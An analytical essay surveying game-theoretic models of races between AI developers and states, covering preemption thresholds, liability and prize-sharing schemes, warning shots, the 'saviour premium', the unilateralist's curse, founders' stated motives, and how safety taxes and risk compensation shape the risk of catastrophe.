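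In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, the shared cost likewise stops affecting a developer's choice only if the rival accelerates. In other models, holding back can achieve something even when the rival races. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, where a state that pauses may still win, evenly matched states pause even against a racing rival once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds 8.9 times the value of a safe victory. This "unilateral break threshold" falls to about 2.2 if uncertainty about the technology doubles.

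Restraint is also possible when the danger depends only on the leader. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continuously. The risk of disaster rises as the more advanced firm gets further ahead of safety. A higher risk favours pacing, where firms slow capability work so that it does not outrun safety work. The firms can respond to each other throughout, whereas Tan's game ends at the first deployment.

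Tan's argument shows how fragile restraint can be. Either state may act early to preempt the other, so holding back makes sense only if a state expects its rival to hold back both now and later.

An analyst should therefore ask why a developer is sure that its rival will deploy. If the rival thinks q is below its own q*, the developer's restraint won't change its mind, though evidence about the risk might. If the rival is willing to hold off but fears that the developer won't, assurance could still change its mind.

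### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. This claim is too strong if the states are in a stag hunt, where a pause can succeed by changing what each state expects the other to do. But if a rival will deploy regardless, the payoffs do have to change, and Tan proposes two ways to change them.

The first is liability that falls on the leader alone. Before deploying, a developer would have to put money into an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and would lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan wants the money in place beforehand because nobody would be left to collect damages after an existential disaster. If the leader loses K when its system fails, the preemption threshold rises to (I + qK)/(1 − q). With D = 10 and an 80% chance of success, a K of 10 raises the threshold from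 1.25 to 3.75, where the leader breaks even. A K of 20 raises it to 6.25, the planner's threshold. Tan calls this the double liability rule because K must be twice D.

In his formula, the leader loses K only if its system fails, but in the scheme he describes, it loses K for any uncertified deployment, safe or not. A certain loss deters more strongly than a possible one, so a K of 2qD would be enough, which is 4 in the example instead of 20. The scheme would then depend on whether the certifier could tell a safe system from an unsafe one, which may be impossible if alignment is hard.

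Tan accepts that no company or state could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. He sees liability as most useful for severe but survivable failures, and notes that smaller sums would still help. A K of 5, for instance, doubles the threshold to 2.5. He also expects that a leader might consider total dominance worth the forfeit. Because his players are sovereign states, it is also hard to see who could make the United States or China post collateral.

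Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower receives a share S of its total value, the preemption threshold becomes I/[(1 − q)(1 − 2S)]. An equal split removes any advantage from going first. In the same example, a share of 25% doubles the threshold to 2.5, and a share of 40% raises it to 6.25. The suicide region disappears at 40%, because leading and following are then equally good at the point where both states break even. The share needed to eliminate it rises with q and D, and is about 45% if the chance of success is 50%.

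In Gan's model, if arriving early did not affect who won the prize, companies would slow down so much that the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, compared with 6% if one rule set the pace for all of them. Removing the contest for the prize has less effect when racing is less dangerous. It closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule when racing carries a 75% risk, but 69% when racing carries a 25% risk. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, letting the loser keep 30% of the value of victory lowers the unilateral break threshold for evenly matched states from 8.9 to 5.9.

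A windfall clause is a practical form of prize-sharing in which companies promise in advance to give away much of any enormous profit from AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show how it reduces enmity, which measures how bad a rival's safe success is on a scale where 1 is as bad as a disaster. Suppose enmity is 0.6, so winning is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 0.4. Each firm pledges half of its winnings to good causes, and both firms value the donated half, whoever donates it, at 80% of what it would be worth to the winner to keep. Winning is now worth 0.9 and losing safely 0.6. The loser gets two thirds of what the winner gets, so enmity has fallen to about 0.33, and firms have less reason to cut corners.

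Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to join the clause when the race is more dangerous. They suggest that it should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm gives up its profits alone. The main weakness is enforcement, since a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The model also treats the prize as divisible, like money. Military dominance is much harder to share, and a state that expects its rival to achieve it has little reason to trust that rival's promise to be generous afterwards.

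### Would a warning shot slow the race?

Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race, though many people expect one to frighten competitors into cooperating. His examples are a trading system that sets off a financial collapse and a model that cuts power to hospitals to balance an electricity grid. After such an event, the states would raise their estimates of D, but D cancels, so each would still want to go first. If each thought its own system safer than its rival's, the shock could even speed them up. Tan thinks a warning shot would help only if it led governments to introduce liability or prize-sharing.

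This follows from the model if a disaster changes only D and the rival is certain to deploy. A real disaster might also raise q. If it cut the expected chance of success from 80% to 50%, the preemption threshold would rise from 1.25 to 2, which is a small effect.

A bigger objection is that a warning shot may change what each side expects of the other. In the stag hunt with W = L = 1, D = 9 and q = 20%, a developer should deploy if it thinks its rival is more than 56% likely to do so. If a disaster convinced the developer that D was 18, this threshold would rise to 78%, and a developer that put the rival's chance of deploying at 70% would switch from deploying to holding. If it knew that the rival had seen the same disaster and drawn the same conclusion, it would also lower its 70% estimate, which would strengthen the case for holding.

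A warning works in this way only if both sides believe it and each knows that the other does. A developer's private evidence may not be enough. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, considers two laboratories that can each show the other evidence of danger. In the model, even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action, partly because a rival may suspect that the sender is exaggerating the risk to slow it down. The evidence is most credible when the rival is almost able to verify it independently.

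A public disaster avoids some of this suspicion, but people may disagree about its cause or meaning. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) argues that an effective warning shot must, among other things, come early enough, surprise people, be clearly linked to AI and turn them against further development. An AI-assisted pandemic could easily fail to meet these conditions. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and governments might respond to a new pathogen by using more AI to prepare for the next one.

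Cyberattacks present a similar problem, since the obvious response is to build better AI for defence. A striking military use of AI could be worse still because, according to the essay, governments might see it as an opportunity and invest more. In Tan's terms, such an event would raise both W and D, but only the increase in W would affect a state that was sure its rival would deploy.

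## Comparing one's own safety with a rival's

The shared loss drops out of the comparison between leading and following only if both systems are equally likely to fail, and many developers think their own system is safer. Suppose a developer puts its own failure probability at 10% and its rival's at 20%, and expects the rival to deploy if it holds. Going first gives it a 90% chance of gaining W and a 10% chance of losing D. Holding gives it an 80% chance of losing L and a 20% chance of losing D. Its gain from going first is the difference:

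(1 − own q) × W + (1 − rival's q) × L + D × (rival's q − own q)

The W term is the prize, weighted by the chance that the developer's own system is safe. The L term is the defeat the developer avoids, weighted by the chance that the rival's system would have been safe. The D term, which Tan calls the saviour premium, is the disaster the developer expects to prevent by deploying a safer system in place of a riskier one. With W = L = 1 and D = 9, the three terms are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, so the total gain is 2.6. If D were 99, the premium would be 9.9 out of a total of 11.6.

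A developer's view of how its safety compares with a rival's can affect its incentive to deploy first more than its view of how safe its own system is. D multiplies only the difference between their failure probabilities, so any risk they share cancels out.

| Change in the developer's beliefs (W = L = 1, D = 9) | Effect on its gain from going first |
|---|---|
| Both systems are 10 points more likely to fail | −0.2 |
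| Only its own system is | −1.0 |
| Only the rival's system is | +0.8 |

The premium also lowers Tan's preemption threshold, which was a prize of 1.25 when the investment was 1, D was 10 and both sides had an 80% chance of success. If a state thinks its rival's chance is only 75%, the threshold falls to about 0.6. At 70% it falls to zero, and the state would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Tan concludes that those who worry most about disaster and about their rivals' safeguards have the strongest incentive to race. The same formula gives a negative premium for a state that thinks it is less safe than its rival, so greater fear of disaster makes that state more willing to let the rival go first.

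The premium exists only if the rival would otherwise deploy. Suppose a developer's system has a q of 20% and its rival's has a q of 40%. If the rival would hold, deploying lowers the developer's average payoff by 1.0. If the rival would deploy, going first raises it by 3.2. A developer that can be sure of going first should therefore deploy if it thinks the rival's chance of deploying is above 24%. If it thought both systems had a q of 20%, the threshold would be 38%.

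### Does harder alignment hasten a careful developer?

People often say that alignment is hard for everyone and that some developers handle it better than others. To see the combined effect of these beliefs, let k be the common difficulty, and let the chance of success be e^(−k) for a careful developer and e^(−2k) for a careless one, where e is about 2.718. The careless developer's chance is always the square of the careful one's. W and L are each 1, D is 9, and each gain assumes that the other developer deploys if this one holds back.

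| Difficulty (k) | Careful developer succeeds | Careless developer succeeds | Careful developer's gain from going first | Careless developer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 37% | 3.1 | −1.2 |
| 1 | 37% | 14% | 2.6 | −1.6 |
| 2 | 14% | 2% | 1.2 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.2% | 0.5 | −0.4 |

As alignment gets harder, a careful developer's incentive to deploy first rises and then falls. Moderate difficulty reduces a careless rival's chance of success more than the careful developer's, so the careful developer gains more by going first. Extreme difficulty leaves both with little chance of success, so who goes first matters less. The gain from going first peaks when the careful developer has about a 63% chance of success, and it stays above its starting value of 2.0 until that chance falls below 25%.

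The numbers in this illustration are invented, and the shape of the result depends on the assumptions. The gain rises with difficulty at first only if D is greater than W + 2L, which is 3 here. If a disaster were only twice as bad as losing, greater difficulty would reduce the incentive from the start. Squaring the chances also matters, because it makes difficulty affect the careless developer more. A flaw that nobody could fix would affect both developers proportionally. With k at 0.5, adding an even chance of such a flaw would halve the careful developer's gain, from 3.1 to 1.6.

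At a k of 0.5, a careless developer that accepts its place in the ranking lets the careful one go first, because going first itself would leave it 1.2 worse off. It would hold back even if the careful developer did too, since deploying alone would give it −5.3. The careful developer then has no reason to hurry, because deploying alone would give it −2.9. It has reason to hurry only if its rival rejects the ranking, underestimates the danger or values winning much more highly.

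The rival may well reject the ranking. If each developer thinks it is the careful one, each expects to gain 3.1 and both rush. If each is equally likely to be first, the chance that the first system is safe is 49%, compared with 61% if the careful developer went alone. The 49% does not include any harm from the rush itself.

The result changes if a developer is unsure whether it is the careful one. At a k of 0.5, a developer that sees an even chance of being the careless one gains 1.0 on average, half of what it would gain if alignment were easy. It has to be at least 74% confident that it is the careful one for the difficulty to make it more eager to deploy than it would be at a k of 0.

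### Giving up some safety to win

So far the developers have fixed levels of safety. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post based largely on joint work with Nuño Sempere, asks when a developer should move resources from safety to capability. It sets the value of a disaster at zero and measures other outcomes from there. The developer should make a small shift only if

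(relative fall in its chance of success) ÷ (relative rise in its chance of winning) < relative expected loss if the rival wins

"Relative" means as a share of the current value, so a rise in the chance of winning from 50% to 55% is a relative rise of 10%. The right-hand side compares the developer's expected outcome if the rival wins with its expected outcome if it wins. It equals 1 − (1 − enmity) × (rival's chance of success ÷ own chance of success).

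With W = L = 1 and D = 9, enmity is 0.2. If both developers are equally safe, the right-hand side is also 0.2, so a developer should accept at most a 0.2% fall in its chance of success for each 1% rise in its chance of winning. Suppose moving staff would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 55% but lower its chance of success from 80% to 78%. In relative terms, success falls by 2.5% and winning rises by 10%, a ratio of 0.25. This is above 0.2, so the developer should leave the staff where they are.

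If the rival is only half as likely as the developer to succeed, the limit rises from 0.2 to 0.6. A developer that believes it is much safer than its rival therefore has a reason to become less safe. But a developer with a 60% chance of success facing a rival with a 90% chance has a limit of −0.2, so it should move resources towards safety even if that makes it more likely to lose.

The post reaches a more hopeful conclusion than earlier models because it assumes that putting more resources into capability improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. If whoever put in slightly more were certain to win, a developer could capture the whole prize by sacrificing a tiny amount of safety, and rivals would keep undercutting each other. When extra resources only improve the odds, a small sacrifice brings a small advantage, which may not be worth the lost safety.

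The post also considers a reckless rival that is likely to win. As the developer shifts resources to capability, its chance of winning rises linearly to 50%, and its chance of success (a safe outcome if it wins) falls linearly to the rival's level. The post's original answer was wrong. A commenter showed, and the author accepted, that a developer that cares only about a safe outcome should shift resources only while its chance of winning is below 25%. For example, it might start with a 10% chance of winning and an 80% chance of success, against a rival with a 20% chance of success. The overall chance of a safe outcome is then 26%. Shifting resources until the developer has a 25% chance of winning raises this to 29%, but copying the rival completely lowers it to 20%. The 25% threshold depends on the assumption that both changes are linear, but the example shows how some haste can be justified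 even when copying the rival completely is not.

### The unilateralist's curse

Developers find it hard to judge whether they are safer than a rival, and those that act on such judgments may be the ones that have judged worst. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a general version of this problem, in which several people who all want the common good can each take an action that affects everyone. Each person acts if their own estimate of the action's value is positive. If the estimates contain random errors, the most optimistic person decides for the group. Similarly, the winning bidder in an auction is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

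In their model, the action's true value is −1, and the errors in people's estimates of it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone wrongly takes the action about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one takes it is about 50%, even though nobody is selfish and the estimates are unbiased on average. The problem also arises when any one member can spoil a joint effort. An agreement among AI developers to hold off is such an effort, since the developer with the lowest opinion of it can end it.

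One of their examples is close to the saviour premium. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission might produce a bomb, and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on one, so he confided in colleagues and started the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

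Tan presents the saviour premium as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it, whereas the premium exists only because the value of deployment depends on who deploys. The curse applies directly to the absolute judgment of whether to deploy at all. If five laboratories can each deploy a dangerous system and four correctly think q is too high, the fifth decides for all of them. If a rival is certain to deploy anyway, the only question left is who should go first. A similar selection effect applies to that question, because the developer with the most inflated view of its own care has the largest premium.

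Other assumptions of the model also fit AI imperfectly. Developers want the prize as well as the common good, which makes premature deployment more likely. Their errors are also correlated, because they use similar methods and read the same research. Each additional laboratory therefore adds less risk of a new mistake than in the model, but if all the laboratories are too optimistic for the same reason, they will not discover this by consulting one another.

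The curse also depends on people acting naively on their own estimates. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that a rational person would consider only the case in which his choice matters, when everyone else has decided against acting. Their restraint is evidence that he is wrong. In a group of 15 people whose impressions are right 75% of the time, someone with a favourable impression should act only about 15% of the time. The essay finds that a majority vote avoids mistakes far more reliably. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the same kind of adjustment but doubt that real people can usually make it. This adjustment is also less useful in a race, because a rival preparing to deploy has given no sign that it thinks deployment unwise.

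Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in such situations become less willing to act alone and may, for instance, defer to a vote. They warn that if only those capable of acting can vote, the vote may exclude people who never acquired the ability because they thought the project unwise. This applies strongly to AI, since a vote among leading laboratories would leave out most of the researchers who declined to build one because they thought it too dangerous.

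They also concede that history may not support the principle, because much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* presses this objection. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, argues that the curse often does little harm. For example, a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. An AI deployment that cannot be reversed has no such trials after it. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare and extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three descriptions.

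### What founders said about entering the race

Several founders of AI companies gave reasons of this kind for joining the race. In a May 2015 email, published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was coming anyway, he wrote, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". In June he proposed a lab where safety would be "a first-class requirement", and in November he suggested bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

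In his May email, Altman gives the premise behind the saviour premium, that someone else will deploy anyway, but he does not claim that Google would be less safe. Musk's objection to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was about power. In February 2016 he wrote that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Another email in The Tech Emails Files, an online archive, expresses concern that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, "could create an AGI dictatorship".

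Not all outsiders accepted that OpenAI would be safer. In January 2016 a correspondent not named in the archive warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to publish its work might increase the danger to the world. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, accepted that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, complete openness could help someone unscrupulous. He answered that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI.

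OpenAI's 2018 Charter goes further than most such statements because it commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A developer with a negative saviour premium should yield to its rival in this way. But OpenAI would have to recognise the other project as safety-conscious, and a company that believes it is the more careful one may never do so. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capability.

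Musk made the safety argument more directly in April 2023, when he announced a ChatGPT rival called TruthGPT. He accused Google's co-founder Larry Page of not taking AI safety seriously and thought his own system "might be the best path to safety", TechCentral reported. He also complained that ChatGPT had a liberal bias, according to Fortune (2023). When he launched his company xAI that July, he said his best idea for safety was an AI that tries to understand the universe, because it would find humanity interesting, according to Dezeen. That is a hypothesis about how to align AI, and it offers little evidence that xAI would be safer than its competitors.

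Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the most developed argument that a safety-focused organisation needs access to the most advanced systems, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic acknowledges that such work could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It also describes three levels of difficulty that resemble the rise and fall in the illustration above. If alignment is easy, the stakes of Anthropic's work are much lower. At intermediate difficulty, its main contribution is to find safe methods and spread them. If alignment is essentially impossible, nobody should build very advanced AI, and Anthropic's task is to gather the evidence and raise the alarm.

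In *Anthropic*, his published notes on this document, Matuschak objects that it never discusses the founders', funders' and employees' incentives to accelerate. He argues that anyone who claims to be able to resist such pressures owes a long justification. The objection is strong because a comparison of developers' safety concerns how they will behave late in a race, when those pressures are greatest.

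Tan reads the statements of Altman, Musk and Amodei as claims to be more competent at safety than their rivals. This reading fits Anthropic's document and Musk's remarks in 2023 fairly well. It fits the early OpenAI emails less well, because they are at least as much about who would hold power.

### When the judgment can be right

A developer's claim to be safer than its rivals can still be true. Developers differ in how much they invest in safety, and Tan suggests that rational differences in investment would create a real saviour premium. If safety research requires access to leading systems, a careful developer that stays far behind may never acquire the skill it needs to be safer.

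The claim also requires a rival that will deploy regardless. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends this premise in a 2025 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He says many of those involved want to race, and rejects the idea that everyone wants to slow down but feels forced to compete. If he is right, one careful developer's withdrawal would leave the field to less careful ones. He thinks Anthropic is managing to combine racing with safety, though as an employee he has an interest in that conclusion.

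*Against racing to AGI* accepts that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but argues that such certainty is implausible and that a country's conduct affects its opponent's. A rival may also slow down only partly, as the other companies do in Gan's model when one holds back. The careful developer then needs to weigh the saviour premium against the extra haste that its own entry provokes.

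If a developer held back for safety reasons even though this put it at a disadvantage, that would be good evidence that it is safer than a rival. Anthropic reports that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before deploying it publicly, by which time the model's lead over other public systems had shrunk. This is some evidence that Anthropic will give up an advantage. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic can align a far more powerful system, or that it would wait again with a competitor close behind.

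The case for deploying first is therefore strongest for a developer that has a comfortable lead, a record of holding back even when that put it at a disadvantage, and safety methods that have caught failures its rival's methods miss. The rival must also have had a fair chance to agree to hold off, and refused. Few developers meet all these conditions. A developer that trails its rival has a particular problem, because it can deploy first only by speeding up.

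### Hurried safety and disliked values

Developers often calculate their premium from the safety they would achieve without hurrying. Tan's model shows why this is a mistake. The chance of success after τ months of safety research is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the rate of learning. Suppose a careful developer would reach 80% after twelve months, but its rival will deploy after six with a 60% chance of success. The careful developer multiplies the 20-point difference by a D of 9 and finds a premium of 1.8. But to go first, it has to deploy before the six months are up, when its own chance of success is only 55%. The premium is then −0.4, and its total gain from going first falls from 3.2 to 0.7. It may still want to go first for the prize, but it can no longer justify doing so on safety grounds.

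Another mistake is to count a rival's bad values as bad safety. A dictator's AI might do exactly what the dictator wants. In the formula, L should account for that outcome, and the rival's q should account for the risk that the rival loses control of its system.

This confusion is easy to miss because fear of a rival's victory and fear of its poor safety can produce the same incentive to go first. Let W be 1, D be 9, and the developer's own q be 20%. If the rival is equally safe but its victory would be ruinous, with an L of 5, the gain from going first is 4.8. The gain is also 4.8 if L is 1 but the rival's q is 60%. The two cases have different remedies, though either could cut the gain to 1.6. In the first, a credible promise to share power could lower L to 1, while in the second, giving the rival better safety methods could lower its q to 20%. A developer that counts a single concern in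 both L and the rival's q gets a gain of 6.4, which is a third too high.

When enmity is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, and the rival's failure probability drops out of the formula. When enmity is above 1, a safer rival is a stronger reason to go first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who feared that reasoning similar to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. An official who reasons this way may talk about the rival's recklessness, but would not be reassured to learn that the rival had become more careful.

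In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky distinguishes a "caution" frame, which concerns how and when people develop powerful AI, from a "competition" frame, which concerns who develops it. A developer can test which one is driving its decision by imagining that its rival had fully adopted the developer's safety methods. If it would still want to go first just as badly, its reason is the rival's values or the rewards of being first.

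## Choosing how much safety to give up for speed

A developer usually has more options than deploying or holding. It can test for another month, restrict what its system may do, or skip part of the safety work. Each option changes both its probability of failure and its chance of being first. A belief about the safety tax, which is how much speed a developer loses by being safer, can affect a race quite differently from a belief about the danger.

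### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model of the trade-off between safety and speed. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's s, regardless of the other teams' safety levels, and otherwise causes a disaster.

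Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If W is the winner's gain, L is the loser's loss and D is the loss all teams share in a disaster, then e = (W + L)/(W + D).

In the basic case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. (Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous.) Suppose all teams choose the same safety level, s, and one considers cutting its own by a small amount, ε.

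- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally safe rival, so the team gains εse/μ on average.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made disaster more likely by ε. The cost is ε/n.

The gain equals the cost when s = μ/(en). If this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

For example, suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and μ is 1. If both take full precautions, each expects a payoff of 0.5. A team that cuts its safety to 0.9 raises its chance of winning from 50% to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.54, so its rival has reason to cut too. Once both teams are at 0.5, neither gains by cutting further, since going down to 0.4 would lower a team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.24. Each team then expects half the payoff it would have expected if both had stayed fully safe.

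| μ | Disaster risk, two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 88% | 75% | 95% |

Taking full precautions always lowers a team's score by one point, so μ shows how much capability matters compared with safety precautions. When μ is 0.5, a team that skips all precautions beats any team that takes them all, however capable. A low μ is therefore one precise sense in which alignment is hard, because skimping on safety makes a team much faster. Believing that alignment is hard in this sense makes a race more dangerous, and can do so even if the belief is false. For example, if two teams with an enmity of 1 think μ is 0.5 when it is really 1, they will choose a safety level of 0.25 and run a 75% risk. They would have chosen a safety level of 0.5 if they had known the true value.

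Believing that a disaster would be very harmful has the opposite effect, because a higher D lowers enmity. With W = L = 1 and D = 9, enmity is 0.2, and two teams take full precautions if μ is at least 0.4. If D is 99, that threshold falls to 0.04. D affects the decision here because the developer can reduce the risk from its own system. D would cancel out if the developer could only choose between leading and following at equal risk.

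Teams don't change their precautions because they believe failure is likely whatever anyone does. If a flaw that nobody could fix halved every team's chance of success, the gain from winning and the loss from skimping on safety would both halve, so s would stay the same.

### What makes the tax high or low

A low μ also makes a race more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning more. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Gan varies decisiveness without changing the technology. If a head start mattered half as much as in the baseline, the three companies would devote 8% of their computing power to capability research instead of 50%, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. If it mattered twice as much, they would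 devote 95% and the risk would rise to 81%. A developer that expects to catch up after a late start can therefore do more safety work, even if that work is slow.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) represents the safety tax by a separate quantity, θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. Developers divide computing power between safety and performance. In one example, performance grows with the square root of the computing power used for it. The odds of avoiding disaster grow with the square root of the computing power used for safety, but higher performance reduces them if θ is above zero. Doubling both amounts of computing power multiplies these odds by 1.4 if θ is 0, leaves them unchanged if θ is 1, and multiplies them by 0.7 if θ is 2. Cheaper computing power therefore makes a race between identical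 developers safer when the tax is low and more dangerous when it is high.

The tax can even be negative if customers reject unsafe products. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were capable and safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that can charge business customers more for safer AI because they bear some of the costs of unsafe AI. Competition among these customers generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. This gives us good reason to expect providers to guard against everyday failures, but customers have much less reason to pay extra to prevent a rare catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

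Researchers can also try to lower the tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measures it by how complicated a safety technique is to implement and how much it degrades a model's general capabilities, and predicts that developers will prefer techniques that score low on both. The paper's technique, adding synthetic data to the ordinary training mix, requires no new algorithm and only marginally affects capabilities. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a technique like this would raise μ and make the race safer.

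### Two ways for alignment to become easier

Alignment could become easier because full precautions slow development less, or because skipping them is less dangerous. The second kind of progress can make a race worse.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. If such a team instead causes one with probability k, and precautions reduce this risk proportionally, the probability of disaster is k(1 − s). This gives the following results for two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.

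| Risk with no precautions (k) | Safety level the teams choose | Disaster risk in the race |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 67% | 0 | 67% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 20% | 0 | 20% |

As carelessness becomes safer, the race at first becomes more dangerous. Dropping a precaution still gives a team the same lead but adds less risk than before, so teams drop more of them. Once teams have dropped every precaution, making carelessness even safer reduces the danger. The race becomes safer than it was originally only when k falls below 50%.

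Risk compensation means taking bolder action because the action has become safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies it in a race between two states that learn about a technology over time. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level in each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, at level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of disaster. At level 3 the technology is completely safe.

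In one example, enmity is 0.3, the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1, and each use of the leader's weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster. The states change their behaviour when the risk of deploying the most powerful version crosses about 17%, and again when it crosses about 20%. The last column of the table follows from the example's parameters.

| Risk of the most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
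|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version | 3.7% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the most powerful version | 9.4% |
| 16% | Both deploy the most powerful version they can | 17.1% |
| 8% | Both deploy the most powerful version they can | 8.6% |

Reducing the most powerful version's risk from 18% to 16% nearly doubles the total risk, while reducing it to 8% lowers the total slightly. If that version's risk starts at 25%, no reduction the example allows lowers the total. The most powerful version is always riskier than the weaker version, which carries a 5% risk, so the total stays above 5% once both states deploy the most powerful one.

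These are the safest equilibria available, and the states may end up in less safe ones. When enmity is higher, states deploy their most powerful versions even at greater risk. A safety improvement is then more likely to help, because states are showing less restraint that they could abandon in response. Stafford and colleagues therefore expect risk compensation to matter most where states are holding back. Major military powers, for instance, have refrained from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, and after a partial advance in safety they could decide that the weapons are good enough. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes do more good by improving the safety of a less powerful version, so that states choose it instead.

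In Gan's model, risk compensation cancels only part of the benefit of better safety research. If each month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the companies kept their original pace. But they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. For larger improvements too, the speedup cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. The companies also speed up if each month produces 25% less knowledge, because delaying then improves safety less, and the risk rises to 89%. Companies can therefore race faster whether they believe that waiting improves safety slowly or quickly.

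Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, gives an example in which competitors cancel the whole benefit of a safer technology. Each player, such as a company or a state, decides how tightly to restrict its technology. A catastrophe occurs if the loosest restrictions exceed some unknown limit, and the risk rises in proportion to how loose they are. If the technology became half as dangerous at every level of restriction, the players would loosen their restrictions until the risk returned to its original level, unless they first ran out of restrictions to remove.

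None of these figures is an estimate for AI, but they suggest asking whether a new safety method makes careful development faster or careless deployment less dangerous. A method that automates safety testing mainly speeds up careful development. One that makes an untested model somewhat less likely to misbehave reduces the danger of careless deployment, which may encourage developers to release models untested.

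Safety measures can arguably backfire even when a developer has no rivals. *AI Safety* (2024) compares them to a climber's chalk, which helps her climb higher, where a fall would be much worse. Similarly, a safety measure could postpone an AI system's first failure until the system is powerful enough to do more harm. This argument assumes that failure is inevitable, so it doesn't apply to a measure that prevents the failure or gives developers time to learn how to prevent it.

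### Laggards that gamble

A developer's position in the race also affects how much risk it will take. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, two tied states at level 2 each have an even chance of winning safely if both wait. Either state gains by deploying the weaker version at once only if the risk of disaster is less than half the product of enmity and the chance that the attempt ends the race. If enmity is 0.3 and the chance of ending the race is 50%, the risk of disaster must be below 7.5%.

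A laggard faces a harder choice because it is less likely to win by waiting and understands the same technology less well. In one illustration, it runs an 11% risk where a state that had caught up would run 1%. If enmity is high and the technology works well enough to give it a real chance of winning, the laggard deploys despite the risk. Helping it catch up then makes the race safer, since it could achieve the same performance at much lower risk. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to win, it waits. Helping it catch up then makes the race more dangerous, because two states deploy instead of at most one.

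Stafford and colleagues compare such laggards to runners who are behind but could still win by cutting a corner. Runners much further back give up. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also took more risks when they fell behind.

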